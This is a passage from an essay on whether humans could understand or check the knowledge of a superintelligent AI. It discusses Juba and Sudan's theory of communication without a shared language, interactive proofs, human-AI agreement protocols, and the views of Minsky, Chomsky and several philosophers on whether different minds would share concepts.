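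Most of these extremely long proofs would be as far beyond an AGI's reach as beyond ours. Only proofs too long for a person to read but short enough for a computer to produce could separate people from machines. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced such a proof. They showed that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

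A list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured as required, and a person could check it in a few days. The proof that the numbers up to 7,825 can't be took up 200 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much text as someone could read in a lifetime at eight hours a day. People understand exactly what the result means and how the computer searched for it. But the proof gives no short reason why the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825, and there may not be one.

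A question of this kind can arise even about a machine slow and simple enough for anyone to follow. In 2024 participants in an online project identified a Turing machine with six states and two symbols, which they named Antihydra. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts only if at some point it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about as often as heads and tails, the machine almost certainly runs forever, but its discoverers could not prove this. Slowing Antihydra down would not help them prove it, because each step is already easy to understand.

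An AGI might tell people that one of its results had no short description, but it would usually be unable to prove this. Chaitin showed that for every consistent formal system there is some number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its description length is more than L bits. If a system could do so for every L, a program could go through the system's proofs in order until it found one showing that some string had a description length above L, and then print that string. The program would need only the system's axioms, the number L and a few instructions. For a large enough L, the program would be shorter than L bits, yet it would print a string that supposedly had no program that short. So when people or machines fail to find a short description, they can rarely be certain that there isn't one.

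### Speed and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in his 1997 reply to Bostrom. He wrote that a sped-up human brain would be superintelligent if intelligence meant raw computing power, but not if it meant what he called "smartness".

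Slowing down a speed superintelligence would remove its advantage. If engineers copied a human brain into a computer and ran it 10,000 times faster than normal, an observer who slowed it down by the same factor would see an ordinary person thinking. A quality superintelligence would still be smarter than its observer at any speed, just as a dog that thought 10,000 times faster would still lack human intelligence.

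Bostrom's examples of differences in quality include people who lack one particular ability. People with congenital amusia can have normal hearing and intelligence but be unable to recognise a simple tune, and there is little reason to think playing it more slowly would help. He suggests that all humans may lack certain other abilities, and that nobody has noticed because nobody has them.

However, people can understand an ability they don't have. *Superintelligence* also notes, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. Biologists can explain how a bat uses echoes to find a moth, and engineers have built sonar, although no biologist could catch a moth that way. An AGI might have a similar feel for the shapes of molecules. Chemists could learn why its method worked and test its predictions without acquiring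 that feel themselves.

Aaronson does not deny that an AI could be smarter than people. In a 2022 exchange that began with *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, he and Steven Pinker discussed whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Aaronson gave a qualified yes and Pinker a strong no. The writer Sarah Constantin then pointed out that Pinker accepts the general factor of intelligence, or g, a statistical measure of the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. She asked whether g might still make sense somewhat above the highest human level.

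If general intelligence (g) involves something besides speed, an AI could exceed people in that. But psychologists derive g from differences between people, and IQ scores show only where someone stands relative to others, so "ten times Einstein's g" has no defined meaning. A high score also doesn't show that people with lower scores couldn't follow the high scorer's ideas once someone had explained them.

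Teaching experiments could help distinguish a gap in speed from a gap in quality. If an AI were merely faster, people who spent longer studying its ideas should keep catching up. If its thinking were better in quality, their progress on some of those ideas might stop at a certain point, even with more time.

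## Communication without a shared language

Teaching experiments depend on the AI and its pupils sharing a language. People and chatbots share one because chatbots learn from human writing, but two minds that had developed separately might not. Each might be able to run any program the other could and still not know what the other's signals were for.

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), Juba and Sudan asked whether a human could ever make sense of a radio message from an extraterrestrial who shared no language or background with us. They were also thinking of computers, which can't use a new printer until someone who knows both machines writes a driver for it. In the published version, *Universal semantic communication I* (2008), they suggest that two machines might instead use their "universality as computers" to learn each other's behaviour. This is close to the hope behind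 the five-step argument, and Juba, Sudan and Oded Goldreich turned it into theorems. In their theory, a user wants something and a server can help, and either could be a person or a machine.

### Success without matching meanings

Juba and Sudan rejected the standard that communication succeeds only if the user and server attach the same meanings to the signals, because no procedure could guarantee that they do. Suppose two people have perfect dictionaries of each other's languages, except that one dictionary swaps "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and so on for every such pair. Unless they can compare these words with something in the world, their conversation will make complete sense to both of them. A workable theory therefore has to accept any conversation that the parties can't distinguish from a success. It also needs a further condition to exclude conversations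 with a silent server, because a user can't distinguish one silent server from another.

Their solution was to judge a conversation by what the user wants from it. If the user wants to know whether a number is prime, swapping "left" and "right" makes no difference. If the user wants to meet the server at the left-hand door, one of them will wait at the wrong door, which will reveal the mistake.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) traces this view to philosophers such as John Dewey in the 1920s and later Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein imagined a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of calls such as "slab!" The assistant understands the call if he brings a slab.

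A recent experiment shows that the left-and-right problem can arise without anyone tampering with a dictionary. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, had pairs of software agents invent a code from scratch. In each round, one agent saw a red or green light and sent a signal, and the other agent opened or closed a switch. Neither knew in advance which action went with which colour, and the sender never saw what the receiver did. They only learned whether they had earned the reward. After 10,000 rounds every pair was earning the full reward. In about 40 per cent of the 1,000 runs, the agents read the signals in the same way, but in another 40 per cent they read them in exactly opposite ways. If the right response to red is to open the switch, the opposite readings look like this:

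| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal sent for red | x | y |
| Signal sent for green | y | x |
| Action on receiving x | closes | opens |
| Action on receiving y | opens | closes |

In one experiment, two agents could communicate successfully while reading the same signal in opposite ways. When agent A saw red, it sent x, and agent B correctly opened a switch. If A had received x, it would have closed the switch, because B used x to mean green. This mismatch caused problems only when a third agent joined. Only pairs with shared readings could settle on a code that worked with the newcomer. When three agents communicated with one another from the start, they almost always developed shared readings. No people took part, but the experiment was meant to represent groups of humans and machines that perceive the world very differently. It suggests that testing a code with several partners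 can catch errors that years of success with a single partner would not reveal.

### Helpful servers

Nobody can learn anything from a server that stays silent or answers at random, so the theory assumes that the server is helpful. Juba and Sudan call a server helpful for a given problem if some efficient user could reliably get the right answer from it for every input, whatever messages the server had received before. A user is efficient if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The user that the server can help may be quite different from the one now trying to talk to it. A server that understands only French counts as helpful even when the current user knows no French, because a French speaker could use it.

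The condition about earlier messages rules out a server that changes its code between replies on a secret schedule, or one that permanently stops replying after the first misunderstanding. This matters because a user who shares no language with the server will send many meaningless messages before sending a sensible one.

### Interactive proofs and PSPACE

In Juba and Sudan's original setting, the user wants the answer to a yes/no question that is too hard for it to work out. Even if the server sends the right answer, the user has to recognise it as an answer and know it is right. Proof-carrying code, described earlier, lets a weak computer check a stronger one's work by reading a finished proof. An interactive proof also lets the weaker party ask questions. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes such a proof as an exchange between a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power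 and a more powerful prover that the verifier has no reason to trust.

Suppose a colour-blind man doubts that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. So when she answers correctly 20 times in a row, he is convinced that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

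In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, though perhaps only after a very long time. One example is deciding who will win a game of Hex, in which players take turns placing stones on a board and each tries to connect two opposite sides, if both play perfectly. A program can examine every possible game while storing only the current one, but there are about 10²⁰⁰ orders in which to fill an 11-by-11 board. PSPACE also includes the travelling-salesman problem and many questions that engineers ask about their designs. *iSMC* (2026), for example, applies interactive proofs to software that checks whether a system has a required property.

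The main technique behind Shamir's theorem lets a verifier check an enormous sum without adding it up. For example, a prover might claim that the four values of f(x, y) = x + 3y + 2xy, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 10.

1. The prover adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open, which gives 4x + 3. The verifier checks that this formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10.
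2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The formula 4x + 3 then gives 23, so the prover must now show that f(5, 0) and f(5, 1) add up to 23. It sends f(5, y) = 5 + 13y, and the verifier checks that 5 and 18 add up to 23.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 2. The prover's latest formula gives 31. The verifier works out f(5, 2) for itself and also gets 31, so it accepts the claim.

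If the prover had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a different formula in step 1, because the values of 4x + 3 add up to 10. Two different straight lines have the same value for at most one x. So if the verifier chooses x at random from a million numbers, the prover almost certainly has to defend another false claim in step 2, and step 3 will probably expose it. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. The full proof of Shamir's theorem needs further techniques to convert every PSPACE problem into a form that a verifier can check this way.

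### Trying every interpreter

Juba and Sudan combine interactive proofs with a brute-force search for an interpreter, a program that turns the user's questions into signals for the server and the server's signals into answers. The user proceeds as follows:

1. List all possible programs, starting with the shortest.
2. Take a program from the list, set a time limit, and use it as the interpreter.
3. Guess that the answer to the original question is "yes" and try to carry out an interactive proof of this, with the server acting as the prover through the interpreter. Then do the same for "no".
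4. If either proof passes repeatedly, give that answer and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The user returns to each program with longer and longer time limits, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. The questions a prover must answer are PSPACE problems, and Juba and Sudan choose the user's problem to be one of the hardest in PSPACE, meaning that any other PSPACE problem can be quickly translated into it. The user can therefore translate every question for the prover into the kind the server already answers, so the server doesn't need to know anything about interactive proofs.

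Suppose the user wants to know who wins a Hex position, and the server is an expert that replies only in an unknown code. With a wrong interpreter, the server receives gibberish and the user reads its replies as random answers. These answers almost never pass the proof's checks, because an interactive proof protects the verifier from every possible prover, including a merely confused one. A helpful server can help some efficient user, and that user's program is on the list being searched. When the search reaches that program, the proof passes and the user has the answer.

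In the talk *Universal Semantic Communication*, Sudan (2009) asked whether the user has learned the server's language, and answered on a slide, "Formally No!" and "Functionally Yes!" The interpreter is not guaranteed to be correct for any other purpose, but the user must have learned something, because it can now solve problems that were far beyond its ability.

### What the user can learn from any helpful server

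Juba and Sudan proved that a single user of this kind can solve any PSPACE problem with any helpful server that is powerful enough. For each server, the time the user needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, but the power depends on the server.

They also proved that no user can do the same for problems beyond PSPACE, however much the server knows. If a server could solve the halting problem, a user who spoke its language and trusted it could ask whether a program halts, but trust is not enough without a common language. Sudan outlined the reason in a talk. Suppose that, because of a misunderstanding, the server always gives whichever replies will end the conversation soonest. A program with modest memory can work out those replies, so it can simulate the entire conversation, including the user's verdict. If the verdict were always right, the program would solve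 the problem, which contradicts the assumption that the problem is beyond PSPACE.

PSPACE is therefore the limit both for a user who understands the server but doesn't trust it and for one who trusts the server but doesn't understand it. In either case, the user can rely only on what it can check. Juba and Sudan's theorem requires only that, for any server the user might meet, the user might also meet servers that use each efficient, reversible recoding of that server's language.

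### The password

The search time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest interpreter that works, because there are about 2^k programs of k bits. At a million tries a second, trying every 60-bit program would take about 36,500 years. If someone who knew both parties gave the user a 60-bit interpreter, the user could read it almost instantly.

No cleverer method can avoid this search in general. Juba and Sudan imagine a family of servers, each of which ignores any message that doesn't begin with its own k-bit password. Each server is helpful, because a user that knew its password would get all its answers. Suppose some user could succeed with all these servers in far fewer than 2^k steps. If that user were paired with a server that never replies, it would give a verdict before it had tried every password. A server with one of the untried passwords would also have stayed silent,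 so the user would have given the same verdict. That verdict must be right, because the user succeeds with every server in the family. The user must therefore have solved the problem without any help.

Juba and Sudan's impossibility result assumes that some PSPACE problems are too hard for any efficient program, even one that uses randomness, as most complexity theorists believe. If this were false, the user could answer its own questions and would not need a password.

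Real devices have passwords of this kind even when nobody wants to keep anyone out. Juba calls them "magic strings" in *Compatibility among Diversity*. For example, a file for a PostScript printer is expected to begin with the characters "%!PS-Adobe". That is 80 bits in the usual encoding, so someone guessing blindly would have about 10²⁴ possibilities to try.

### Sensing progress

One criticism Sudan listed in his talk was "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" People mostly communicate to get things done or find things out, and the other party may be no better at computing than they are. For example, a printer is useful because it can put ink on paper, and a weather station is useful because it has a thermometer.

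Goldreich and his co-authors extended the theory to such goals by adding an environment, which is everything outside the user and the server, and a referee, which judges from the environment's states whether the user has achieved its goal. The referee is a mathematical device, and the user may never learn its verdict. The user therefore relies on sensing, a way to tell from its own observations how well things are going. Juba gives the example of controlling a warehouse robot without knowing its command language. A camera pointed at the delivery bay could show whether the parcel has arrived.

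Good sensing is both safe and viable. It is safe if it never reports success when the goal has not been achieved, except perhaps in very rare cases, so a light that is always green is unsafe. It is viable if some way of working with the server leads to a report of success, which rules out a light that is always red. Goldreich and colleagues proved that a user with safe and viable sensing can achieve its goal with any helpful server by trying one strategy after another and dropping each one that isn't working. An interactive proof is the special case in which the goal is an answer and the user can sense whether it is correct. Sensing is also necessary for a goal that the user has to achieve once and then stop. Juba and Sudan (2008) had already proved an early version of this in *Universal Semantic Communication II*, showing that a user can achieve a goal without a common language exactly when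 some suitable related goal is verifiable.

Their paper also considers a teacher testing whether a student can solve a type of problem that the teacher can already solve. The teacher has to limit the computation used to interpret the student's replies, since otherwise the interpreter might solve the problems itself. The same concern arose with Rule 110, where a sufficiently elaborate translation of the input could do all the computation.

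For goals that go on indefinitely, such as printing whatever arrives each day, the theory allows a limited number of failures. The user can act on its best current guess, spoil a few pages and try another strategy. But some mistakes cannot be undone, and a user who cannot tolerate even one needs a different approach.

Another of their theorems shows that if a user's sensing is safe with every helpful server, it is also safe with every other server, including malicious ones. A helpful server can behave exactly like a malicious one until it receives the right password, so if a malicious server could fool a user's sensing, some helpful server could too. A user who wants to be able to communicate with every helpful server therefore needs sensing that malicious servers can't fool.

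### Overlapping expectations

The password result assumes that the user has no idea which passwords are likely. In practice, someone who designs a server usually has certain users in mind, and users have some idea of what servers are like. Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, represent both sets of expectations as probabilities. The server's designer gives each possible way of using the server a probability, and so does the user. The overlap between them, written α, is

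α = Σ min(P(u), Q(u)), summed over all ways u of using the server

where P(u) is the user's probability and Q(u) is the designer's. Suppose the designer expects 50 per cent of users to follow convention A, 30 per cent to follow B and 20 per cent to follow C. The user gives A a 10 per cent chance and puts the other 90 per cent on D, which the server does not recognise. The only overlap is the 10 per cent that they both give to A, so α is 0.1.

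The user picks programs at random according to its own expectations, instead of going through every program in order. Juba and Sudan proved that the time the user needs then depends on the overlap and on how well the server works with the users its designer had in mind. The length of the interpreter no longer matters separately.

A server might respond only to messages in a particular 30-bit convention. A user who guesses blindly has 2³⁰ possibilities, about a billion, to try. A user whose expectations give the right convention a 1 per cent chance will find it after about a hundred tries on average. Because the user also doesn't know how long to give each try, the bound that Juba and Sudan proved on the total time grows roughly with the square of 1/α. Even so, a vague hunch greatly shortens the search. If a user is torn between two theories of the server, and one gives the right convention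 a 1 per cent chance while the other gives it none, the user can divide its guesses between them and will need about 200 tries.

More informative feedback also helps. If the server told the user how many of its 30 bits were right, the user could change one bit at a time and would need at most 31 tries. Juba reports that he and Santosh Vempala found a case where somewhat richer feedback made the search exponentially faster.

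Juba and Sudan compare their model to a USB port, which can work with many kinds of device because each device begins by identifying itself. This works only if the port and the device already agree on how a device identifies itself. Their theory shows how much shared expectations help, but it doesn't explain where those expectations come from. "Whether different minds would share concepts" discusses the views of Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician who designed a language called Lincos for radio messages to aliens, and Marvin Minsky, who argued that aliens would have some of the same ideas as people.

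### The price of a translator

The invariance theorem for description length, which the first section mentioned, gives the same picture from another angle. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the description lengths of x on the two machines. The constant c does not depend on x. It is the length of the longer of two translators, one that lets U run programs written for V and one that does the reverse.

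A single translator of fixed length is enough for everything that either machine could ever express, but this may not remove the language barrier, because the theorem sets no limit on c and doesn't help anyone find the translator. Juba and Sudan write that treating such a constant as harmless was the flaw in their earlier work. A translator of 1,000 bits, for example, would be about as long as one English sentence. A person who knew both languages could dictate it in a few seconds, but nobody could find it by guessing blindly.

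Universality therefore makes communication possible, because a translator between two universal machines always exists. Finding it may take too long, depending on how much their expectations overlap, whether the user can check its progress, and whether the server is helpful. The expectations of people and language models already overlap a great deal, because the models learned from what people wrote. The password result is about strangers, so it is no reason to expect a chatbot to be unintelligible. It would become relevant if AI systems developed their own conventions and people had little idea what to expect.

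### Agreement and checking between people and AI

Recent work on people and AI mostly assumes that they can already read each other's messages. Some of it is about how long they take to agree, and some is about how a person could check what an AI tells them. Both give further reasons to value shared expectations and checkable goals.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages a person and an AI must exchange before their estimates of some quantity, such as how good a plan is, are probably close. Aaronson (2005) proved that if they begin with the same prior probabilities, the number depends only on how close the estimates must be and how certain the two need to be of getting that close. Without shared priors, the limit Nayebi proves also grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task with 30 yes/no features has about a billion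 states, so even two perfectly rational parties might need an impractical number of messages.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more encouraging result for two parties who deal with many cases and learn the outcome of each. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model take turns giving predictions about each patient until they agree. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Neither has to be perfectly rational or share the other's priors, but both must be calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. They must also be calibrated across just those cases in which the other party has just given a particular prediction. Given enough cases, their predictions come within 0.1 of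 each other in at most 1,000 rounds for 90 per cent of cases, and their final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones. If they exchange recommended treatments instead of numbers, the corresponding limit is 100 rounds. Much like sensing in the theory of Goldreich and his colleagues, the outcomes let each party correct itself without knowing how the other thinks.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) adapt interactive proofs to a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes. The AI makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. The person accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails. Each additional check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

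One of their examples is checking a matrix product, the result of multiplying two square tables of numbers. Multiplying two 10-by-10 tables takes 1,000 multiplications, whereas a randomised check needs at most 300 and misses a wrong result no more than half the time. If five independent checks are all done correctly, a wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing them all. With 20 checks, the chance is at most about one in a million. But if the person slips on 2 per cent of checks and each slip makes the check fail, a correct result has a 90 per cent chance of passing five checks and only a 67 per cent chance of passing 20. Under their assumptions about mental effort, Zhang and colleagues find that five small checks can meet targets for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected results, while multiplying the tables directly with the same total effort cannot.

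They have not tested this on people. In simulations with a second language model as the verifier, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of exchange between models, concedes that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs "do not transfer" to such exchanges. The paper therefore uses the exchange to decide which answers to report and which to withhold, not to prove any of them correct.

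Nayebi points out a more basic obstacle. Shamir's theorem applies to mathematically precise problems, and it can fail when the right answer depends on human judgements that the verifier can only ask for one at a time. In the sum with x and y, the verifier tested the prover's claim by setting x to 5, although only 0 and 1 had any meaning in the original sum. A formula can be evaluated at 5, but if 0 and 1 stand for rejecting and adopting a plan, 5 doesn't stand for any option a person could judge. Interactive proofs could therefore let people check an AI's claim about Hex long before they could check its claim that a policy is fair.

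### What the theory leaves out

The user in Juba and Sudan's theory may get a correct answer without knowing why it is correct. For example, someone who had checked a proof that White wins a certain Hex position would be certain of the result without having learned anything about how to play. The theory shows how a person could benefit from an AGI's knowledge without understanding it. This weakens the case that people would be helpless if premise 4 (the step from simulating a mind to understanding it) were false, but it does not support premise 4.

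The theory also barely covers parties with conflicting aims. Goldreich and his colleagues extend it to two parties with separate goals, and show that each can achieve its goal if the other is helpful to it. They leave open when one party's best strategy will also be helpful to the other. A seller who wants a high price and a buyer who wants a low one may understand each other perfectly and still fail to agree. An AI with its own aims might answer only some questions, or help only in return for something. Safe sensing would protect the user from false claims that the user could check, but it couldn't make the AI answer.

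A user may also be unable to sense whether some goals have been met. For example, a person might want to know whether an AI that uses the word "red" experiences red, and if so whether its experience is like theirs. The AI could use the word correctly in every conversation with or without such an experience, just as the two speakers with a faulty dictionary could talk sensibly forever about left and right. Those speakers could discover the error by meeting at a door, but nobody knows of a comparable test for experience.

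## Whether different minds would share concepts

Juba and Sudan proved that strangers can find a common code much faster if their expectations overlap, but they assumed the overlap. Marvin Minsky had earlier suggested where it might come from. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argued that people and aliens would be able to converse because any two intelligent species would think in similar ways.

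Minsky expected aliens to have the ideas of objects, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into subgoals, partly for a reason he called "economics". Every creature has limited space, time and materials, and an intelligent one needs ways to represent its situation so that it can manage them. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations. A creature that stored whole scenes would never meet the same one twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it divides scenes into objects, it can apply what it learned about one predator to the next. An AI system with far more memory and speed might need subgoals less, just as a lookup table can solve the Rubik's cube without them.

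His other reason, "sparseness", is that for some very simple ideas, every similar idea is far more complicated. A mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will therefore find these ideas early, wherever it evolved.

Minsky had no such hopes for storms, which Wolfram is willing to call intelligent. He used "intelligence" for the ability to solve hard problems, and storms don't seem to solve any. He also excluded coral animals, although they build structures larger than the pyramids, because their methods took an immense time to evolve. He thought intelligence was distinguished by solving new problems quickly.

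### Machines that count

The idea of sparseness came partly from an experiment by Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow. They studied the first few thousand Turing machines, starting with those that had the fewest rules. Some machines just stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky regarded this as a fragment of arithmetic. He thought a machine that counted in a different way would need so many more rules that no growing mind was likely to find it first.

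He also suggested trying to build a number system that leaves out 4. If 2 plus 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Carrying on in this way leads to the following system:

| Ordinary number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In the new system, 5 plus 5 is 9, which is 4 plus 4 under other names. Making two numbers equal changes the arithmetic itself. If 139 equals 145, then 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 is 3. People use this kind of arithmetic for clocks and weekdays, but it doesn't work for counting objects such as sheep.

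Minsky argues that small sets of rules can have vast consequences, but that there are few small sets. If the consequences are changed slightly, there will therefore rarely be an equally small set of rules that produces the new version.

A theorem that Minsky does not mention supports his view of arithmetic. Some number systems obey all the standard axioms of arithmetic but contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no computer program can do addition in any of these systems, so presumably no alien could use one in place of ordinary arithmetic.

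A mind can be intelligent without exact counting if its way of life doesn't require it. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, are as intelligent as anyone else, but they appear to have no words for exact numbers. In experiments, they could match a row of objects one for one while it was in view, but they made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were.

### How much depends on the list

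Minsky did not examine whether another way of listing machines would have given the same result. Turing machines work on a strip of cells, where lengthening a row of marks is one of the easiest operations. The sample was also small. By one common method of counting, there are 64 machines with two symbols and one working state, 20,736 with two working states, and nearly 17 million with three. The first few thousand machines on that list would have at most two working states.

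The family of cellular automata that includes Rule 110 provides a different list, with 256 rules. Starting from a single black cell, six of them produce a solid black row that grows steadily at one end or both, so something like counting appears early on this list too. But other rules do interesting things that look nothing like counting. Rule 90 draws nested triangles, and Rule 110 can run any program. A mind that searched this list would find a universal computer about as early as it found counting.

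The invariance theorem for description length does little to show that different minds would share concepts, because two machines' measures of simplicity can still differ by as much as the length of a translator between them. If the translator is 1,000 bits long and an idea takes 20 bits on one machine, the theorem allows it to take up to 1,020 on the other. The theorem is therefore least informative about the simplest ideas, which are the ones Minsky relied on. He could reply that evolution starts with simple machinery and would not produce a brain that has chess built in but not counting. This is plausible, but it is a guess about evolution on other planets that no theorem supports.

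Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He assumed that the aliens would want to cooperate. He also thought people might be unable to communicate with much more advanced minds, because his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival and controlling their surroundings. He still hoped that people could talk to such minds about the use of space and time. He expected sparseness to fail at some point, since complicated ideas can have all kinds of variants. An AGI's most advanced ideas, which people would most need explained, would probably be complicated, so the argument would help least with them.

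Minsky also applied sparseness to the old worry that two people might mean different things by "green" without noticing. He thought one of the two meanings would probably be vastly more complicated, so both people would learn the simpler one. This reply doesn't work when both meanings are equally simple, as in Juba and Sudan's example of a dictionary that swaps "left" and "right". The software agents that invented a code for red and green lights also settled on opposite readings about as often as on matching ones.

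### Lincos and universal grammar

The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, his language for messages to aliens, in 1960. A Lincos message begins with arithmetic, and the sender transmits many examples, such as one pulse, then a new signal, then two pulses, until the receiver can work out that the new signal means "is less than". Later lessons introduce time, and then conversations in which characters set each other problems. In one, a character asks for the number that gives 10 when multiplied by 4. The answer 10/4 gets the reply "bad", while 5/2 gets "good". Both answers are true, so the receiver can learn that "good" means something other than "true".

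Minsky expected sparseness to support the mathematical and physical parts of Lincos, and even its small models of social life. But the social parts need more than sparseness, because a receiver could understand fractions without knowing why anyone would prefer 5/2 to an equal fraction such as 10/4.

Noam Chomsky once thought that grammar would be an obstacle to understanding aliens. In his theory, children can learn a language because they are born with a universal grammar, a set of principles that all human languages follow. According to Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I*, he told Omni magazine in 1983 that an alien language would very probably violate these principles, and that people could not then learn it as they learn English or Swahili. On this view, people could still understand aliens eventually, but they would have to study the language slowly over generations, as scientists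 study physics.

Chomsky later changed his mind. According to Mental Floss' *Linguists Say We Might Be Able to Communicate With Aliens*, he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in a paper for a symposium on messages to extraterrestrials that alien grammar would very probably be based on the same operation as human grammar, which they call Merge. Merge takes two items and forms a set that contains both, without changing either. Merging "the" with "book" gives {the, book}, and merging "read" with the result gives {read, {the, book}}. Because Merge can apply to its own results, it can build sentences of any length. It also provides a way to count, since applying it repeatedly to a single item produces nested sets that can stand for 1, 2, 3 and so on.

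Watumull and Chomsky (2020), in *Rethinking universality*, give the argument in more detail and rely heavily on Minsky and Bobrow's experiment. They reason that an evolutionary search through the simplest computations would soon find something like Merge, just as Minsky's search soon found counting. In the same way, octopuses and fish separately evolved very similar eyes, because the laws of optics allow only one good design for an eye of that kind.

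The argument has the same problem as the list, because Merge is among the simplest operations only if sets are among the basic materials. Other speakers at the symposium were more cautious. Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels expected alien languages to combine small meaningful units into larger ones, but pointed out that some linguists doubt that even all human languages have nouns and verbs. Gonzalo Munévar argued that creatures with different senses and brains would not develop similar science, or even similar mathematics. A shared grammar would not provide a shared vocabulary either, since someone who knew that an alien sentence had the form {A, {B, C}} would still have to find out what A, B and C meant.

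Watumull and Chomsky also discuss an argument close to the five-step argument. A universal machine can run any program, and a theory is a kind of program, so a mind that was a universal machine could understand any theory. They find this "not obviously false". But a mind that generated every possible theory, true and false, would still have to find the good ones. It therefore needs limits on which hypotheses it considers, and Watumull and Chomsky think the limits on human minds may be unique to humans. If they are right, people and an AGI could have the same grammar and still think of different explanations.

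### Four philosophical arguments

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. He gave no argument there, but the rest of the book suggests one. Words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, as "slab!" does on a building site. A lion takes no part in promising, buying or joking, so if it spoke English, its words would lack the activities that give them meaning. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a study of neural networks, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues similarly take the remark to mean that the lion's goals, instincts and perceptions are too different from ours. The argument is weaker where human and lion lives overlap. Both eat, sleep and raise young, so people would understand a lion that said it was hungry.

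W. V. Quine's argument in *Word and Object* (1960) applies to any two speakers, however alike they are. A linguist is studying an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean rabbit parts or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same". If that word might mean "belongs to the same animal as", the answer doesn't rule out rabbit parts. Quine concluded that conflicting translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. The linguist and the speaker could still hunt rabbits together successfully. Minsky would say that both of them start with the simplest idea, a rabbit.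 Quine agreed that translators prefer simple manuals, but he thought simplicity made a manual convenient rather than true.

Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) is about concepts that depend on a form of experience. Bats perceive the world through echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down and catching insects by ear, but that only shows what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. Nagel argued that studying the bat's brain doesn't help either, because science usually makes progress by setting aside how things seem from a particular point of view, and here that point of view is what the scientist wants to understand. He concluded that there may be facts humans could never express or comprehend. His argument doesn't extend to everything a bat knows, since biologists can explain how it finds a moth.

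Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable language. To treat a creature's noises as speech, a listener has to work out the creature's beliefs and the meanings of its words together. Suppose a friend watches a two-masted boat called a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Either he has mistaken the position of the rear mast or he uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. The listener can choose between these explanations only by assuming that most of the friend's other beliefs are true. A listener who could find no shared beliefs would have no reason to call the noises a language. Davidson considered the objection that an alien's sentences might be true but untranslatable. He answered that we can't understand what it means for a sentence to be true without relying on its translation into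 words we understand.

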